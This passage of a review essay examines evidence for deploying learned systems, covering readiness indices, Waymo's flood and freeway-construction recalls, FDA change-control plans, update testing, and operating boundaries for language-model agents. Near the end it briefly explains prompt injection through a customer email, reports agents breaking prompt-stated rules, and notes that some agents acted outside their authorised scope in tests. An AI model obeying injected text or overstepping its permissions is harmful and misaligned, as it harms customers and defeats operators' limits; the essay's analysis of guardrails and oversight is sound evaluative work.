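One weak area lowers this geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. One agent with scores of 52.04, 92, 92 and 93 gets 80.0 instead of the 82.3 an ordinary average would give. A serious defect or missing evidence also caps the total below the level needed for release.

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve agents, one for each combination of three models, two sets of instructions and tools, and two fields (healthcare and finance). He calculated each agent's score from 25 test exchanges and used ten others to decide whether it passed or failed. Passing agents scored higher than failing ones in almost every comparison, with an AUC of 0.98.

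The published scores undermine Bousetouane's case for combining the four areas. Every agent that passed had a behaviour score of at least 96, and every agent that failed had one of at most 52.04, so behaviour alone separates them perfectly. Its AUC should be 1, but the paper reports 0.80. The cap for agents with a serious defect never changed a score, because those agents were all below it already. The outcome was another test of behaviour, so an agent with no accountable owner could still pass. This experiment doesn't show that the index's governance score predicts anything, though the index may be a sensible checklist. Bousetouane also works for ProofAgent.ai, and the tool that includes the index both created and scored the tests.

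A larger run of 10,000 exchanges supports a narrower claim, that a competent system needs both a capable model and good instructions and tools. The strongest model failed 49% of the deliberately difficult exchanges with poor instructions and tools, and 0.8% with better ones. The weakest model failed 52% even with the better set.

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) assess the institution that will use a system. They look at five areas: approvals and workflow, data, human oversight, long-term funding and legal compliance. They classify the institution as not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot or ready for broader deployment, without adding the five areas up into a score.

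The evidence comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs. The team had data and an early model within two months, but extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months because each site had to agree. The other project looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. It began as a different project, which failed a test of learning eligibility because the necessary data didn't exist, and the team abandoned it. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a way to refer children for help and a comparison with existing screening.

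Legara and colleagues say that both projects stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons. That is only partly convincing, because one obstacle was unrepresentative data. If the photographs come from a dozen schools, nobody knows how well the model works on children elsewhere, and that is a gap in competence evidence whatever its cause. Legara and colleagues present the cases as illustrations, not a validated study, and two cases can't support their claim that each of the five areas is independently necessary.

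Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, rate a project's maturity from a written description. Their scale runs from 1, where only basic principles exist, to 9, where a system has proved itself in sustained operation with monitoring. The level depends mainly on whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, realistic conditions or real operation. Known gaps in six areas, including the quality and legality of the data, can cap that level. For example, a system in a real-world pilot would reach level 7, but doubts about the legality of its data might cap it at 3. Seven language models judge the evidence and the six areas, and a fixed rule takes the lowest value. Another model then reviews the result and may lower it, but may not raise it above the caps.

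The researchers tested this on graduate theses and report that the panel avoids the inflated ratings that a single language model gives. The test measured how consistent the ratings were, so it doesn't show whether highly rated systems work once deployed. The method also scores a topic as neutral if the document doesn't mention it, whereas Bousetouane's index treats missing evidence as a reason to block release. A neutral score is fair to a thesis that had no reason to discuss data law, but in a deployment decision it would let a company keep a high rating by leaving out its problems.

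Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, ask whether an improvement can be attributed to one new component. They require separate evidence that the component was present, that it had a chance to act, that it changed the plan, and that the change helped. They replayed past demand from three retail datasets with and without various additions to a stock-planning system. One control changed only 15 of 681 plans, so it could explain little of the whole system's performance. A component that planned several periods ahead helped in several settings with long delivery times, but raised costs by 7.6% when capacity was tight. Rules that predicted "no change" in 599 cases were wrong in 19 of them.

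This is the most informative of the four tests, because it compares outcomes with and without the component under the same conditions. But it is still a simulation on old data with invented cost weights, and the organisation has to weigh any benefit against the expense of maintaining the component. The four observations would suit the hospital well, because a sepsis alert may be installed and never fire, fire without changing treatment, or change treatment without helping the patient. The Michigan figure of 183 cases is an upper limit on the number of patients whom earlier antibiotics might have helped, not a count of lives saved.

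None of these tests compared organisations that followed a readiness scheme with organisations that didn't, so they can't show that any scheme prevents bad deployments.

### Delay, shared evidence and learning in use

Separate decisions can cause long delays, as the school system's six months of negotiations show. Delay does harm when the learning system would have helped. But work on the separate decisions can overlap. Suppose the hospital needs two months to get permission to use its data, three to train and test the model, and four to hire and train nurses. Done in sequence, these take nine months. If hiring starts on the first day, they take five. The hospital then risks paying for nurses it doesn't need if the model fails, but saving four months may justify that risk. Regulators can also shorten later reviews by approving certain model changes in advance.

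The decisions also share evidence, which is a more serious difficulty. The rate of false alarms determines both whether the sepsis model meets its standard and how many nurses the hospital needs. Using the same measurement twice is a problem only if it is wrong. Suppose clinicians overlooked a fifth of sepsis cases in the old records. The model learns to overlook similar patients, a test with the same labels counts those misses as correct, and the staffing plan relies on the test. All three approvals then depend on one mistake. An independent review of a few hundred records would do more to prevent this than adding a fourth approval.

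Some competence also can't be measured before use, so the evidence gathered before deployment will never be complete. A silent trial shows whether the model's scores are accurate, but not whether nurses will trust the alerts, ignore them or neglect patients without one. Tests with a safety driver at the wheel can't show how pedestrians react to an empty driver's seat.

The usual solution is to deploy in stages. The hospital can first run the model without showing its alerts to staff, then show them on one ward while nurses continue their usual checks, and then add wards one at a time. Each stage needs enough evidence for its own risks, which are smaller when fewer patients are involved and staff can catch errors. Each stage also needs a decision date and a criterion for stopping, such as more than 20 alerts a day for a week.

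A small trial gives limited evidence. If a ward has 1,000 admissions and 70 cases of sepsis, and the model catches 56 of them, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 88%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring in those admissions. The ward that volunteers for a pilot may also have keener staff than other wards, and Legara and colleagues warn that a system can work in a pilot and then fail for lack of money to maintain it.

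The safeguards in an early stage can fail too. The safety driver in the Tempe collision, for example, was distracted. A human supervisor reduces the risk of a trial only if they can notice an error and act on it in time, so the hospital has to test both the model and its nurses' response to alerts.

Staged deployment also works only if the team tracks which version of the model it has tested. Once the hospital retrains the model on what the pilot revealed, the pilot results describe the previous version.

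## How boundaries and models change after release

Test results can become out of date after retraining, after the developer or a regulator changes the permitted conditions, or after the world changes while the rules and software stay the same. In the formula for the competence envelope, a new model replaces *f*, and a changed world alters the reference distribution *D* or introduces conditions nobody tested. A change to the ODD alters only which conditions the system may enter.

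| Change | Example with the van | Evidence that still holds | Tests to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ODD narrows | The developer excludes fog | Results for the remaining conditions | Whether the van stays out of fog, and what it does if fog forms during a trip |
| The ODD widens | The developer adds snow | Results for the old conditions, if the software is the same | Snow, its combinations with old conditions (such as snow at night), and the passage from one to the other |
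| The world changes | The city installs dimmer street lamps | Success rates in conditions that are still the same | The average, using the new mix of conditions, and anything new on the streets |
| The model changes | The developer retrains the pedestrian detector | The test cases, but not the old scores | Every condition in the ODD, and any runtime monitor that reads the model's internal activity |

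Even a simple narrowing of the operational design domain can mislead someone who looks only at averages. In the earlier example of a model that does badly in fog, excluding fog cuts the overall share of missed pedestrians from about 2% to 1%, although the model has not improved.

### Adding freeways and snow

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways until the end of 2024, because freeways were outside their ODD. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The tens of millions of driverless miles it had already covered on city streets gave some evidence of how the cars handled tasks common to both kinds of road, such as following another car, but none of how they would handle lane closures at freeway speed.

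Waymo is still working on extending its operational design domain to snow. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a method with four steps. Engineers first divide winter into conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to patches of ice, and collect data in places such as upstate New York. They then develop software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and slows the car when its tyres lose grip. Next they validate the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Finally, Waymo opens the service with rules about the local conditions in which the cars may run.

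The order is sensible, but Waymo doesn't say what counts as passing any of the steps. Its "tens of thousands of miles" in snow are too few to measure a crash rate directly, so much of the evidence has to come from the closed courses and the simulator.

Adding snow to the ODD also changes the model. Waymo is building one system for every city, so the software trained to drive in Denver's snow will also drive in San Francisco's fog. Even though conditions in San Francisco have not changed, Waymo has to repeat its tests in fog.

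### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The imaginary van drove into floodwater because nothing on board checked for it. Waymo's car did detect the water, but its software responded wrongly, so a better detector alone would not have solved the problem. The Waymo incident was new evidence that the cars were permitted to drive in conditions outside their competence envelope.

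Waymo narrowed the boundary the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for a fault in shared software. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already applied the interim remedy. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

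The interim remedy restricted where and when the cars drove, so test results for dry roads still held. Waymo mainly had to show that the restriction would keep cars out of floods. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that a month after the first event, cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta and one needed recovery. Waymo suspended service there and in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, according to SFist (2026). Either the weather controls missed the danger, or the cars were on slower streets that the restriction had left open. Better forecasts or a larger safety margin would address the first fault, and a wider exclusion would address the second.

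### Repeated fixes for freeway construction

Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction zones. The company described the events of April to June in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Kelety (2026) reported the November events for the Associated Press in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
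|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how cars recognise and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo paused freeway service |
| 16 to 29 June | None reported | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
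| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a construction zone, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic | California banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

The April measures addressed a different mistake from the one the cars made in May. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs at the ramps. In the Bay Area, they were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones, either because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A test that replayed only the Phoenix events would not have found this problem.

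The June software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. This changed the model, so Waymo's earlier freeway results no longer described the software on the road. The new priorities are a good reason to repeat even tests unrelated to construction. If the software now gives more weight to staying out of a coned-off lane, the car may respond differently to a stopped vehicle or debris in its own lane.

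Passenger rides on freeways apparently resumed later than the date in the filing. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, more than a month after that date. Waymo may have driven on freeways without paying passengers in between.

The halt to freeway service mentioned again in news reports on 20 November was the pause that had begun on 11 November. Kelety confirmed the date with Waymo and the ban with the California DMV. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problems. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

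The ban did not change the software, so it did not weaken the evidence from city streets. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. That was reasonable because a failure near San Francisco is also evidence about the same software in other cities. Waymo can still collect new evidence on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The November incidents do not show whether the June update never worked for this kind of closure or a later release undid part of it. The regulator is investigating a similar question about school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the update.

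### A good average and a bad condition

Waymo's overall crash record is good. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The study is a preprint by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers.

Automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. This left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

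The average does not depend much on the mix of cities. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a reduction of about 67%. But the results vary a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

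This record is compatible with the freeway failures, partly because the study contains no freeway driving. The researchers removed freeways from the human data too, since Waymo's cars did not use them at the time. Whether an incident counts as a failure also depends on the evaluator. Waymo says that the November construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would count as successes in a study of crashes. The DMV was concerned about cars entering places where people were working, whether or not anyone got hurt.

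An average could hide a dangerous condition even if the study included every road and counted every failure. Suppose 1 mile in 10,000 is in a condition where the cars crash 1,000 times as often as usual. The overall rate would rise from 1.28 to about 1.41 crashes per million miles, still 65% below the human average. In that condition, the cars would crash more than 300 times as often as the average human driver.

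To find such a condition, an investigator needs to know how often the cars encounter it. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Seven failures in 10,000 encounters would be a failure rate of 0.07%. But if, hypothetically, only 100 of those encounters were on freeways, seven failures there would be a rate of 7%. Waymo's figure doesn't separate freeway construction zones from others.

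Software updates also make the crash record harder to interpret. By June 2026, Waymo had recorded more than 270 million driverless miles and reported 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer of MIT points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars and software have kept changing, so a different system may have driven the older miles.

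Teoh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers for Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, and 55% below for Waymo itself. The company therefore seems to have maintained its safety as the technology and the ODD changed. This is a reason to trust Waymo's software development in general, but it does not show that each new release was safe in each condition. The researchers also warn that their own results may not apply to places where Waymo starts service later.

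### Getting model updates approved in advance

Medical devices that use learned models raise the same problem for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If every update needed a full review, makers would have a reason to keep an old model in use after building a better one. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each.

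The plan has three parts. In the *description of modifications*, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. In the *modification protocol*, the maker sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, test each new version against pass marks fixed in advance, and release it. In the *impact assessment*, the maker compares the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

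Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published nonbinding final guidance on them for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis alert has an authorised plan for retraining it on recent records from adult wards. The maker can release a new version if, on each type of ward, it catches at least 60% of cases early and at least 25% of its alerts are right. If a new version catches 65% of cases early overall but only 40% on cancer wards, the maker must keep the old one.

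A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, if the maker departs from the protocol, or if it would change the device's intended use. The FDA's ordinary rules then apply, and a significant change needs a new application. For example, the sepsis plan would not allow the maker to extend the alert to children or have it recommend drug doses. The maker usually can't rewrite the plan without going back to the FDA.

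The main advantage of a plan is that the maker has to choose its pass marks before it sees the results, but the plan can only cover changes the maker foresees. Waymo could have planned for routine retraining, but it wrote the June software to correct mistakes it discovered in April and May. A plan also protects only the conditions that have a pass mark. If the sepsis plan had required only an average over all wards, the version that was weak on cancer wards would have been released.

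### Learned, kept and contained

Since a new version can improve one behaviour and damage another, a single score is not enough to approve it. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, studied language models that change while people use them, for example by adjusting their weights between questions. They test each update for three properties:

- *Acquisition*: the model has learned the new information immediately after the update.
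- *Retention*: it still has that information later, when other updates may have followed.
- *Locality*: its unrelated behaviour has stayed the same.

An update passes the test for each property only if its whole uncertainty range is above that property's threshold. It has to pass all three tests, so a high score for acquisition can't make up for poor locality.

The researchers applied these tests to several methods of teaching a model new facts. They tested the methods in different settings, so the table does not rank them.

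| Method | Settings tested | Passed acquisition | Passed retention | Passed locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME, which edits a fact in the model's existing weights | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to protect other knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who tested only acquisition would have approved all 23 settings. The AlphaEdit results show that the standard is demanding but not impossible.

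Whether an edit counts as local depends on which other behaviour the testers examine. MEMIT, an editing method, reduced performance on unrelated questions by about 2 percentage points on one set of facts, within the limit of 5, but by more than 40 points on another. Testers therefore need to specify a reference distribution for "unrelated behaviour", just as they must for competence.

The number of updates is also a poor description of a model's history. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the same number of updates in 24 arrangements, varying how often they updated each group of layers. Its accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%. They recommend recording which updates came before each tested answer, and in what order.

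These experiments used fairly small language models and mostly isolated facts, so the pass rates are weak evidence about cars. The three tests still apply to a release like Waymo's in June. For acquisition, testers would check that the cars avoid construction zones, including zones unlike the ones in the incident reports. For retention, they would repeat those tests on every later release. For locality, they would check that the cars still respond properly to debris, stopped vehicles and ordinary traffic. Complete records of these tests would show whether the November failures came from a fix that never covered the case or from one that a later release had weakened.

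### A better average and a lost condition

Suppose the van's developer retrains the pedestrian detector on thousands of new images of rain. This example uses invented numbers, the shares from the drier city in the earlier example, and the same standard of 0.99 in each condition.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Old success rate | New success rate | In the old envelope | In the new envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
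| Dry day | 70% | 0.999 | 0.999 | Yes | Yes |
| Dry night | 20% | 0.990 | 0.985 | Yes | No |
| Rain by day | 8% | 0.970 | 0.992 | No | Yes |
| Rain at night | 2% | 0.900 | 0.950 | No | No |
| Average | | 0.9929 | 0.9947 | | |

The detector now misses an average of 534 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters, down from 710. Its competence envelope now includes rainy days but no longer includes dry nights.

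If the van's ODD allows only dry weather, the update makes it more dangerous, because misses in the 90,000 dry encounters rise from 270 to 370. The whole improvement is in rain, where the van isn't allowed to drive. The developer could redraw the ODD to include rainy days and exclude dry nights, but the van would then cover 78% of encounters instead of 90%.

The loss on dry nights is easy to miss in a small test. It is best to run both versions on the same cases and count those where only one of them fails. Suppose that in 1,000 dry-night cases, the new version corrects three of the old version's misses and adds eight of its own. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new one would still happen about 11% of the time. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 80, and one at least that bad would happen by chance less than once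 in 100,000 tests.

A developer who finds the loss in time can retrain the model with some of the old dry-night images mixed in, a method called *replay*. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies update language models, describes replay as one of the most common ways to prevent forgetting. Replay works only if the developer has kept the images and still has the right to use them.

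The survey describes a harder version of the problem for companies that adapt somebody else's general-purpose model to their own field. A company that stays with the old model keeps its specialised abilities but can't get past the old model's limits. If it moves to a new one, it has to rebuild and retest those abilities. Jiang and colleagues recommend that companies release an update only after checking for lost abilities, record who approved it and why, and stay ready to return to the previous version. They examined more than 20 specialised models and found that companies rarely combine these practices into a reusable update process.

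The van's developer can restore the old detector in minutes, but its old test results apply again only if operating conditions have not changed. If the city has meanwhile installed dimmer street lamps, the old rate of 0.990 no longer describes the detector's performance on dry nights.

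## Operating boundaries for language-model agents

The van does one job, so its developer knows roughly what kinds of conditions to list, even if the list leaves out floods. A general-purpose language model may summarise a contract in one conversation and suggest a drug dose in the next. Khlaaf (2023) proposed giving such models an ODD too, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security company Trail of Bits.

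### Why a model needs a stated use

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a model's safety without knowing its intended use. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with the severity of the harm, and both depend on the use. A drug interaction that a model invents is harmless in a novel but could kill someone in a hospital. A model with no stated use has too many possible uses for an assessor to list all the hazards. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

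Some general testing is still useful, because some weaknesses of a model matter in almost every use. Aviation authorities similarly certify engines separately from aircraft. But a good general test result doesn't establish that a model is safe in a hospital, just as an engine certificate doesn't establish that the aircraft can land.

Khlaaf's version of an ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money. An assessor picks an application and looks for hazards in combinations of the other four. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represent some skin tones poorly, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. She rates this hazard "critical" and "probable". The assessor then proposes a remedy and rates the hazard again.

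The categories are useful for finding hazards, but most of them don't set limits. An assessor who sees "race" on the list may remember to compare error rates across skin tones, but the category doesn't define a condition that software can check while the system is running. Khlaaf also doesn't say how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, although the rating depends on it.

### What changes when a model can act

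A language-model *agent* is a program in which a model chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a database search or a payment system. Its inputs have no equivalent of rain rate or lane width. Software testers usually sort inputs into classes and try a few from each, assuming the system will handle the rest the same way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works badly for agents. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so two similar requests can lead to very different sequences of actions. Testers have to judge the whole sequence, since an agent can reach the right answer after opening a file it had no permission to read.

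An agent's actions change the conditions it operates in. A self-driving van has no effect on the weather, but an agent that searches a company's files chooses what it will read next. If it keeps notes between conversations, a mistake in Monday's notes can affect its decisions on Friday, even though nobody has changed the software.

An agent may read text written by people who want to misuse the agent. For example, a customer's email can contain a sentence that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its operator, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Checking the email's format doesn't catch the attack, because the sentence is ordinary text.

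An operator can still write a boundary for an agent, but most of the boundary's attributes describe what the agent may do. For example, an imaginary online shop has an agent that handles refunds.

| Attribute | Limit for the refund agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Refunds for goods the shop sold | Mostly the choice of tools; a written instruction tells the agent to decline other requests |
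| Tools | Look up an order, issue a refund, pass a case to staff | The program offers no other tools |
| Permissions | Refunds only to the original payment card | The payment service |
| Data | Only the orders of the customer in the conversation | A filter on the database |
| Users | Customers who have logged in | The login system |
| Duration | At most 20 tool calls per request | A counter |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel a refund for one hour | A delay before payment |
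| Required review | Staff approve any refund that takes an order's total above $50 | The payment service, which looks for a record of the approval |

The last row has to describe what the reviewer does. Khlaaf warns that "human in the loop" can refer to many roles and lists nine, including correcting errors, taking responsibility and being a "warm body". A reviewer who approves 200 refunds an hour without opening an order fills only the last of these roles.

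### Limits in software and limits in the prompt

An operator can write "never refund more than $50 without approval" in the *prompt*, the instructions the model receives, or program the payment service to reject unapproved refunds above $50. The model may misread or ignore a limit in the prompt, or a customer may persuade it to make an exception, but a limit in the payment service applies regardless of the model's output.

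Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such program checks *symbolic guardrails*. They contrast these with training a model to behave well or having a second model watch it, which make violations rarer but don't rule them out. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, a large improvement but still a rate that an airline could hardly accept.

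A program can enforce a rule only if somebody has written it precisely. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining the term. Only seven sets had rules that a tester could verify. Five of the seven had rules for all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

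The researchers then examined the rules for three kinds of agent and decided which rules software could enforce. They wrote and tested a check for each rule they considered enforceable.

| Agent | Rules examined | Rules software can enforce | Share of those that need only a check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| Voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 | 65% |
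| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 | 47% |

Software could enforce 74% of the rules overall, and simple measures were enough for 95% of those. One such measure is a fixed confirmation screen that the model can't skip. Another is a check on a tool call, which might compare the name on a ticket with the name of the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five enforceable rules needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking where a piece of information came from or blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

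When enforceable rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. Hong and colleagues report that software checks eliminated a large class of these violations, while agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that a blocked action produces an error message, so the agent can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

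The 74% figure gives every rule equal weight, regardless of how much harm breaking it could cause, and it was lowest for the medical assistant, where mistakes could be most serious. That assistant's rules are also the least realistic, because its tests came without any and the researchers had language models write them. Software couldn't enforce rules about tone, invented facts or anything that requires common sense. For example, one rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks. An operator could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but then the agent couldn't compensate a customer who writes "I want my money back".

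A software boundary has to be complete and correctly built. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope during tests in 2026.

The refund agent does have one advantage over the van, because the payment service can check a refund before any money moves. A runtime monitor detects that the van has left its ODD only when the van is already in the snow. The fallback for a refund is also simple, since the case can go to staff.

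### How much human review an agent needs

An agent can stay within every software limit and still make bad decisions, so an operator may want people to review some of its work. *READY or Not*, by researchers at Scale AI, presents a method for calculating how much human review an agent needs to reach a target reliability.

The case study uses 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. The operator accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. If *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct and *h* is the reviewers' success rate, the reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

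*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. The researchers use half of the cases to find the cheapest threshold that beats the target by five percentage points, then freeze it and apply it to the other 375 cases. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on *R* is at least as high as the target. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing these results has to test it on new cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% did without it.

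The researchers tested 16 agents. These four show how the results differ at a target of 76%. The accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases, and the other figures come from the second half.

| Model | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
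| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only because people review everything |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicates which of its verdicts are wrong, so the confidence threshold sends more of its errors to review. If running either agent costs $0.50 a case and a review costs $20 (both figures are invented), the total is about $6.42 a case for Sonnet 5 and $8.34 for GPT-5.4.

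A good confidence signal doesn't always reduce review, because some models use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold short of full review met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and better at ranking its own answers, yet it needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Operators should therefore compare agents at several targets.

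The weakest part of the evidence is the reviewers' success rate, which the researchers didn't measure but assumed to be 90% for every case. In practice, reviewers would get the cases on which the agent was least confident, and those may be hard for clinicians too. To allow for this, the paper gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent would still qualify: 68% for Sonnet, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna would therefore fail if reviewers were only slightly worse than assumed.

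The target is also modest. Three of the agents already scored 75.7% without review, and by the same assumption clinicians who handled every case would score 90%. With Sonnet, the operator avoids about 70% of the reviews but accepts roughly 43 wrong verdicts among the 264 that nobody checks. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases. That result is weak evidence about the agents, because the five-point margin raises the requirement to 90%, the success rate assumed for the reviewers. Hardly any threshold could meet that requirement without sending the reviewers nearly every case.

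### Matching a model's abilities to a job

Testing an agent on hundreds of cases is expensive, so a company may first want to know which tasks are worth trying. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this problem to predicting a high jump. An athlete who reliably clears two metres will fail at three, and that height predicts the failure far better than her 85% success rate on past attempts.

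The researchers measured a system's "heights" using about 19,500 questions from 22 existing tests. Two language models rated how much each question demands of abilities such as language, planning and factual memory. A statistical model then estimated the system's ability levels based on which questions it got right. Separately, 410 employees chose their five most important work activities from a list of 18 and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the abilities it needs. A system's suitability for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of its ability levels, the same kind of average as in the ProofAgent Index.

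Prunty and colleagues checked the calculation on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had set. The recovered suitability scores ranked the agents almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.91 where 1 is perfect. But the simulated agents followed the same formulas as the analysis, so the check supports using the method on real systems only if those formulas describe them. The researchers have not compared the scores with results on real workplace tasks, so nobody yet knows how well the method predicts performance.

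The employees also rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work requires. A score can therefore suggest that one system suits a task better than another, but not that either will succeed.

The six real systems from Google and OpenAI ranked in nearly the same order for all 18 activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro always came first, because employees gave high marks to much the same abilities for each activity. A company choosing a model would have learned little more from the 18 rankings than from one. The profiles also describe models without tools or external memory, which can make up for a weakness. The method may help a company decide what to pilot, as Prunty and colleagues intend, but it can't establish that a task falls within an evidenced envelope.

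### When an opponent shapes the conditions

A person who learns an agent's limits can look for the conditions in which it fails, whereas rainfall doesn't depend on the 7.6 mm/h limit in the van's ODD. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail under attack. Suppose an agent mishandles one in 10,000 messages drawn at random from ordinary traffic. An attacker who finds a message it mishandles can send that message repeatedly, so the failure rate on the attacker's messages may be close to 100%.

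Military command and control is the work of directing forces. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced a system of agents that would scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

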